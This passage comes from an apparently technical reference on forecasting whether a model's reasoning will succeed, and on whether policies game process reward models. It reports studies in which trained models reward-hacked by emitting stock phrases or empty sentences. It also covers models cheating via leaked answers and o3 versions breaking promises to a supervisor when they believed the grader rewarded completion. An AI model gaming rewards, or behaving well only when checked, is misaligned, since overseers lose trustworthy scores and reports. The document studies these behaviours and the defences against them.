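A second probe used the same activations but was trained on the mixed labels described earlier, with final labels for correct traces and rollout rates for wrong ones. It scored lost traces above near misses only 40% of the time for the larger model and 36% for the smaller, so it tended to rank near misses higher, as V would.

The labels are the most likely reason the two probes rank these failures in opposite orders. Copied labels are 0 throughout both kinds of failure, so training on them does not push the first probe to score near misses higher. Rollout rates near the end are above 0.1 for near misses and at most 0.1 for lost traces, so fitting them does push the second probe that way. But the probes also differed in other ways, and Subhnil and colleagues did not test the labels separately. Since the same activations support both orders, neither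 probe alone shows how the model itself distinguishes these failures.

It was harder to distinguish problems the model couldn't solve from those where its reasoning went wrong partway through. A classifier using a much wider set of features derived from the activations had an AUROC of 0.72 for the larger model, compared with 0.67 for the best method without activations. The classifier works only on finished traces already known to be wrong, so it could help an operator decide whether to retry a problem but not whether to stop a trace early.

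### Locating the failing step

The baseline uses only the trace's length. It predicts that the failing step comes a fixed fraction of the way through, with the fraction fitted on other problems. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labelled step.

| Model and test traces | Probe's training target | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 2,289 traces | Failing step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
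| 4B, 818 traces labelled separately | Failing step | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, about 2,800–2,900 traces per run | Rollout rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the length-based rule. The average of five probes beat it by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0), but when the training loss was weighted differently, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The probes may therefore detect a little more than length.

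The rule does well because failing steps usually come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the smaller model's traces and 75% through the larger model's. The scoring is also generous, since the five accepted positions cover a quarter of the steps in a 20-step trace. The best reachable value was usually already low just before the failing step, so many of these steps are the end of a gradual decline, with no conspicuous mistake for a probe to find.

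Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the main obstacle, since they ran few rollouts at each prefix and tested only about every second step. Labels matched a more thorough reference 75% of the time when based on 16 rollouts and 64% when based on 8. Because of a processing error, the stored hidden states also came from up to 512 tokens before the end of each step. For the final step, the hidden state came from inside the intended step in only about half the traces, and the researchers did not rerun the tests with corrected positions. All the results come from one model family, so a better probe might still succeed.

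In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro mark invalid steps in traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace, which seems to conflict with the late failing steps. But a model can recover from an invalid step, so the point at which recovery becomes unlikely can come much later. The models and problems also differ. When Zhu and colleagues restarted from just before the error, more than 20% of the failed traces had at least one continuation that reached the right answer. In the rest, none of the continuations tried did, even with the error removed.

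An error may also come so early that there is little correct reasoning before it to keep. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 32.9% of one model's failures, and in about half of those it was the first step. At most 16% of failures therefore had a correct beginning to keep. Retrying with a diagnosis of the error recovered 18.5% of the failures in the training set, compared with 15.1% for an ordinary retry.

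### What the prefix leaves open

Predictors would still miss some failures even with perfect labels. Suppose two traces share prefix 3 of the running example, where V is 3/16. One goes on to 31, as before. The other corrects the sign, which raises V to 0.95, but then miscalculates 25 − 6 as 18. Both reach wrong answers, but the best reachable value at prefix 3 is 0.19 for the first trace and at least 0.95 for the second. A predictor that reads only the shared prefix cannot return both values.

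Subhnil and colleagues prove in general that a function of the prefix can recover the best reachable value exactly only if the prefix already determines that value. The same holds for the position of the failing step. Better training or a larger probe can't remove this limit, although a predictor can still estimate the average.

The prefix and the policy determine V, so the correct forecast at prefix 3 is 3/16 for both traces. A cutoff of 0.5 can therefore count a failure as a miss even when the forecast is exactly right, as with the forecast of 0.75 at prefix 2.

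This limit does not explain why the probes failed to locate the failing step, because the probes trained on that step received complete traces, including the later text. Subhnil and colleagues also did not measure how often a prefix does not determine the best reachable value.

### Which failures can be rescued

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by what fixes them. The researchers tested small models, mostly with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on problems in code, grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science. When a model failed, they ran it again in the ordinary way, raised the randomness at one point in the reasoning, or mixed the model's token scores with those of an earlier checkpoint at one or all positions.

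Of 1,423 cases in which a model had failed a problem at least once, retrying was enough in 43%. In another 37%, retrying succeeded no more than half the time and a different intervention did at least 5 percentage points better. Nothing worked in the remaining 20%. Chance may account for part of the 37%, because that group is defined by comparing retrying with the best of four alternatives. If all five options had the same 30% chance of success and each were tried only three times, 61% of problems would fall into that group.

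Islah and colleagues also tried to choose the intervention from the failed traces' token probabilities alone. This raised the success rate in the middle group from 16.3% to 28.5% but lowered it by 7.2 points outside that group. The overall rate was 37.3%, the same as retrying within the margin of error. An operator can't tell in advance which group a problem belongs to, so the method isn't yet a better default than retrying. The token probabilities did help predict when retrying would work. Retrying rescued 39.6% of problems in one cluster and 65.1% in another.

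### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

Every outcome label also misses the opposite failure, in which invalid reasoning reaches a correct answer. If a rollout from prefix 3 writes 25 + 6 = 19, its two errors cancel and it counts as a success. V is the probability of a correct answer, so even a predictor that estimates V exactly does not measure whether the argument is sound. If V is 0.75 and 30% of the successes depend on invalid arguments, the chance of a correct answer with a valid argument is 0.525.

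Flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer seems to be common. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined 1,920 traces on AIME 2026 problems. It found defects in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with correct ones, so 57.6% of the flagged traces had the right answer. Discarding those traces would be wasteful if only the answer matters, but sensible if someone intends to rely on the reasoning.

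Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry, such as guessing a formula or generalising from a few cases. A panel of three models judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Among answers marked correct, the share reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, the share was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Outcome labels may therefore indicate sound reasoning least reliably on the hardest problems.

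Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. At those error rates, it would overcount shortcuts wherever their true rate was below about 30%, so the low figures for the strongest models could be too high or too low. The definition of a shortcut also covers some valid reasoning. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and searched nearby numbers until it found them. That search establishes the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation, even though the problem's author wanted a different method.

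An instruction to avoid shortcuts, with permission to give up, lowered reported accuracy on hard problems from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, when only solutions without shortcuts were counted. Most of the drop in reported accuracy therefore came from losing solutions that used shortcuts, but the instruction also reduced the number of sound solutions.

### Outside mathematics

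There is little evidence outside mathematics about which failures predictors miss. In the closest parallel, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) restarted two coding agents from many points in 107 failed runs. This took about 330 continuations per run for the stronger agent, whose usable failures all came from 21 of 150 tasks.

In 17 of that agent's 47 failed runs, one step accounted for at least half of the loss in V, while in the other 30 the loss was more gradual. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, often when the agent was still reading code and had just adopted a wrong diagnosis. When four language models named the first mistake, V did not fall at 64 of the 95 steps tested. The full restart procedure is also an imperfect reference, since in simulations it identified the exact step of the largest drop only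 28% of the time.

Better forecasts would still be valuable. When Shen and colleagues restarted the agent at points where the measured V had fallen well below the value of a fresh start, 39% of the new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the old runs had continued. Choosing those points required rollouts, and no probe has matched rollouts at this task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early hidden-state probes on two coding agents had an average within-task AUROC of 0.51, about chance level. In replays for one of the agents, abandoning runs early increased the number of tasks solved only once the AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93.

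Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that linear probes predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction. They also report that their stopping method saves 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single-check alternative. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early signals may reflect the difficulty of the task instead of the state of the run.

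The three kinds of failure also need new thresholds for other kinds of question. On four-option multiple-choice questions, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, well above the cutoff of 0.1. If a model guessed its final answers at random, most of its failures would count as near misses, even though retrying would not improve its reasoning.

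## Whether a model could learn to game the predictor

The failures described so far came from traces that nobody had selected or trained for a high score. Any procedure that favours high scores also favours prefixes whose scores are too high, so a predictor's overestimates matter more when an operator acts on its scores, to a degree that depends on how the operator uses them.

| Use of the score | What sets the policy's reward | Effect on overestimated prefixes |
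|---|---|---|
| Observation | Something other than the score | They stay as common as before |
| Selection among samples | Something other than the score | They survive more often than they should |
| Critic in reinforcement learning | Final answers | Training can favour them if critic scores stand in for the outcome |
| Reward | The score itself | Training makes them more common |

If the predictor is only used to observe, the model gains nothing by fooling it, although the predictor can still become less accurate as training on other rewards changes the model. Using the predictor to stop unpromising traces creates some incentive to game it if the stopping rule also runs during training and counts stopped traces as failures, because the model then benefits from keeping the predicted chance of success high. The model could learn to do this even on traces that will fail, which would make the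 stopping rule useless, but it would still earn the reward only for correct answers.

### Selecting the highest score

Selecting the partial trace with the highest score favours overestimates, even without any training. Suppose 16 partial traces of one problem have continuation values (V) that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictor's score is V plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages about 0.75. Half the variance in the scores is error, so on average half of that 0.25 excess is error, and the selected trace has an average V of 0.625. Selection therefore raises V by 0.125 on average, and the score overstates V by the same amount. If all 16 traces had V = 0.5, the highest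 score would still average 0.68, but selection would not raise V.

Calibrating the scores on prefixes like these would remove the overstatement by moving each score halfway to the mean, but it wouldn't change which prefix is chosen. Calibrating across all problems isn't enough, because many predictors mainly detect how hard a problem is, and the differences between their scores for a single problem may be mostly error.

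*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a search guided by a PRM. One step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the PRM gave it a score of 0.973 and the search ended in a wrong answer. The paper attributes such errors to stylistic features that often accompany high ratings in the PRM's training data. Fine-tuning the policy on traces selected this way teaches it to produce more such traces.

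### A critic's score as a baseline

In reinforcement learning, an update makes each step more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. With the final label Y as the reward and the critic's score f(s) as the baseline, the advantage is Y − f(s), where s is the prefix before the step. The baseline's average contribution to the update is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,f(s)=f(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=f(s)\,\nabla 1=0,$$

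where a runs over the possible next steps. A critic that returned 0.9 for every prefix would make training noisier but would leave the expected update unchanged. Shan and colleagues cite this property when they describe value models as resistant to reward hacking.

The property holds exactly only when the advantage uses the true outcome. Many implementations reduce noise by bootstrapping, which replaces part of the outcome with the critic's later scores. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. If the critic gives one more score, f′, between the step and the outcome Y, the advantage is (1 − λ)f′ + λY − f. The table compares two possible next steps from a prefix with f = 0.5.

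| Step | True V afterwards | Critic's score afterwards | Mean advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Training favours A, the better step, when λ = 1, but favours B when λ = 0.5. Setting λ close to 1 doesn't prevent this in long traces if the critic scores every token, because the outcome's weight is multiplied by λ at each token. At λ = 0.95, an outcome 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6%.

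Unlike a fixed predictor, a critic that keeps learning from outcomes can correct the mistake. As B becomes more common, more traces fail after it, and the critic's score for B falls.

### Turning scores into rewards

When the score itself is the reward, summing raw scores across steps favors longer reasoning. Twenty steps at 0.7 total 14 and five steps at 0.8 total 4, so a policy can increase its reward by adding mediocre steps.

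Paying for the change in score removes this incentive. Suppose a predictor returns 0.6 for the bare problem in the running example, then 0.625, 0.75, 0.1875 and 0 for the four prefixes. The payments are +0.025, +0.125, −0.5625 and −0.1875, which add up to −0.6. For any trace with scores f₀ to fₙ, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t-f_{t-1})=f_n-f_0.$$

If the true outcome Y replaces the last score, the total is Y − f₀. Since f₀ depends only on the problem, the policy can raise its total only by getting the answer right. Without that replacement, the policy can also raise its total by getting a final score that is too high.

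The rewards from any step onwards add up to Y minus the score before that step, which is the advantage with that score as the baseline. Rewarding changes in score is therefore equivalent to using a critic with λ = 1, provided that each step gets credit for all later changes as well as its own.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, and also reward the final answer. They measure this change under a separate policy, the prover, because measuring it under the policy being trained would change only the size of the expected update, compared with using outcome rewards alone.

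The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One option is a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct, so a prefix with value V has the value 1 − (1 − V)^K under the prover. Here are the values after two steps that leave the original policy with V = 0.1 and V = 0.2:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
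| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover distinguishes the steps most clearly, while the best-of-32 prover succeeds from almost any step. Best-of-4 also worked best in searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict progress under Gemma provers and kept the verifiers fixed during reinforcement learning. Policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters ended over 7% more accurate on competition mathematics than policies trained with outcome rewards alone, and they learned five to six times faster. The gains continued after the policies became stronger than the provers.

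Rewarding each step by the prover's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance, failed. The policy learned to start every answer with the words "rephrase the problem". If a strong prover succeeds 90% of the time both before and after such a step, the policy would get a reward of 0.9 for writing it, whereas a reward based on the change would be zero.

This design lacks the full protection of the cancelling sum because each step gets credit only for its own progress, so a verifier error can change which steps training favours. The reward for the final answer limits the harm from such errors, and the accuracy gains suggest that this was enough here.

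### Using the minimum score

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the raw scores but rewards a trace according to its lowest-scoring step. In the padding example, the twenty-step trace earns 0.7 and the five-step trace 0.8. The reward is assigned to the lowest-scoring step and the steps before it, and later steps get none. In practice, the method, PURE, uses a weighted sum that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

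Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on five benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM, minimum score | 49.3% |
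| PRM, minimum score, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training collapsed at step 25 when the process reward model's (PRM's) step scores were summed, even when final answers supplied part of the reward. By step 80, accuracy was about 30%, below that of the untrained model. Using the minimum step score instead delayed the problem but didn't remove it. At step 270 of the PRM-only run, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in all their PRM-only experiments. Some policies ended up writing "Thank you" or nothing at all. The PRM gave these responses high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it couldn't account for the response ending there.

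The table uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it doesn't show the later collapse. Almost all the advantage of adding final answers comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four, the three trained models average between 45.3% and 46.0%. Training remained stable with final answers added, which is a better argument for adding them.

Checking final answers doesn't guarantee stable training, however. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer checker, and within five updates the policy's accuracy fell sharply.

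### High scores with almost no correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems using only PRM scores as the reward. One PRM, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success, so it resembles the forecasters in this reference. The other, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was its minimum score.

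| PRM | Reward | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with one sentence promising to solve it step by step. The sentence contains no error, so its minimum score is high.

When trained with the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had averaged 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed.

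This test was severe because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, which left it little chance to earn reward by solving them, and because the scores were not corrected against final answers. A stronger policy on easier problems might improve for some time before it found a shortcut, as happened in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

The results also show that a fixed test may reveal little about how a predictor will behave as a reward. Tiwari and colleagues searched for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They succeeded with the small Skywork PRM but not with the Qwen one, yet training then exploited the Qwen PRM within 100 steps. Deleting the question was a simpler test and gave a better warning. It lowered the Qwen PRM's average score by only 0.07 and that of a larger Skywork PRM by 0.20, so the scores depended surprisingly little on the problem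 being solved.

DeepSeek chose not to take this risk with its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company abandoned process reward models early in development. It found steps hard to define and judge, and concluded that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training continues, so DeepSeek used fixed rules for reasoning tasks, such as checking the answer. The updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the final model did use learned preference rewards, but only in its last stage of reinforcement learning.

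### Drift and deliberate gaming

None of these results requires the policy to represent the predictor. If a stock sentence happens to score well, training makes it more common, and after repeated updates the policy can come to use it routinely. In deliberate gaming, the policy would represent the predictor, infer what it rewards, and write accordingly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this kind of behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task.

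| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the model believed the grader wanted. In a separate test with harmless choices of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the run, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The tendency to side with users, developers or an invented EU law changed much less.

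These graders judged completed tasks, and the experiment did not include a predictor of correctness, so it is only indirect evidence about predictors. But it suggests that training can teach a model a general strategy of satisfying whatever scores its output. A model with that strategy might exploit a new predictor without first finding its weaknesses by trial and error.

A model that gets a high score through a shortcut isn't necessarily gaming the predictor deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. Changing the model's beliefs about the predictor would help distinguish the two, since a habit should persist while deliberate gaming should change to fit the new beliefs. The distinction matters because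 a model that games deliberately could behave well whenever it expects a check, whereas a habit should appear in any representative sample of traces.

### How likely gaming is

Gaming seems likely, mainly because it occurred in all the PRM-only experiments by Cheng and colleagues and in both runs by Tiwari and colleagues. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that PRMs often select solutions better than outcome models do, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and the reward hacking can be severe. A more accurate predictor would probably delay gaming, but training can still lead the model to write text unlike anything the predictor was trained on.

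The argument that gaming is avoidable depends on how the score is used in the reward. The result about baselines is proven to hold however inaccurate the critic is. Setlur and colleagues got large gains from fixed verifiers by rewarding progress as well as final answers, and Cheng and colleagues kept a training run stable with final-answer rewards for only a tenth of the problems.

On this evidence, a policy will probably learn to game a fixed predictor if the predictor's score is its whole reward and training continues long enough. It gains much less from gaming the predictor when final answers determine most of the reward. Gaming is hardest to correct on tasks without an answer key, because nothing independent of a model's judgement can correct the scores. Rewarding final answers also doesn't ensure valid reasoning, since an invalid argument that reaches the right answer still earns the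 full reward.

A probe needs particular care as a reward, because training can change the activations it reads as well as the text.

### Detecting shortcuts by cutting the reasoning short

A policy can take a shortcut to its reward and still write reasoning that looks normal. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, detect this with forced answers. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the stopping method TRACES and works as follows:

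1. Cut the reasoning at several percentages of its length and force answers at each cut.
2. Give each answer the reward it would earn in training, including any reward from a faulty grader.
3. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning used, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if its area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose forced answers at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a trace earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean, a rough measure of the area, is 0.94. A trace whose final answer depends on its reasoning might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.38.

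To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues trained models on problems with deliberate flaws. In one mathematics set, each problem's ID number was the correct answer, and in another, the grader accepted any negative number. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cheating responses caught and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE had an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning and the trained model's distance from its starting point changed in similar ways in honest and cheating models, so neither measure would have revealed the cheating.

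An early answer isn't always a sign of cheating, because models also settle early on questions they can answer from memory. A model that gets better at mathematics may also need less of its reasoning, which would raise its area without any cheating, although the models that didn't cheat in these tests stayed near their starting level. TRACE also can't assess responses with no reasoning, and one small model learned to produce them.

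The method would probably catch a policy that gets a high predictor score with a stock opening. It might miss one that raises its score gradually through elaborate but empty reasoning, like the policy trained on the Skywork PRM, because the reward would rise only towards the end.

### Checks during training

The most direct check is to compare the predictor's scores with the outcomes of new rollouts. At intervals during training, the operator collects prefixes from the current policy and continues them without selection or steering. High-scoring prefixes matter most because exploitation would appear there. Suppose prefixes scored around 0.9 used to succeed 88% of the time and now succeed 60%. With 200 prefixes from different problems and one rollout from each, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of that size is very unlikely to be chance.

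Such a fall may still be due to an ordinary change in the policy. The operator can test this by training a second policy from the same starting point, using only final answers, and running the same check. If the predictor overestimates both policies equally, the cause is probably a general change in what they write. If it overestimates only the policy trained on its scores, exploitation is more likely.

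A second predictor, kept out of rewards, selection and stopping rules, is an easier way to get warnings of gaming. If the training predictor's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the second predictor's stays at 0.5, someone should read the traces. Building the two differently, for example as a probe and a value model, helps because similar predictors may overrate the same text. The second predictor loses its independence if the operator repeatedly uses it to choose checkpoints, since that is a form of selection.

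Retraining the predictor on new traces corrects the overestimates that the model's training has exposed. The new data should include both the highest-scoring failures and a random sample of all traces, because using only the failures would bias the forecasts downwards. Retraining isn't a complete solution, however. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots, which new labels from the same evaluator would not reveal.

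For this reason, the labels and at least part of the reward should come from checked final answers wherever possible. The answer checker also needs auditing, as the collapse at step 365 shows. Reading a sample of the responses it marked correct, especially the longest ones, might have revealed the repetition before it spread.
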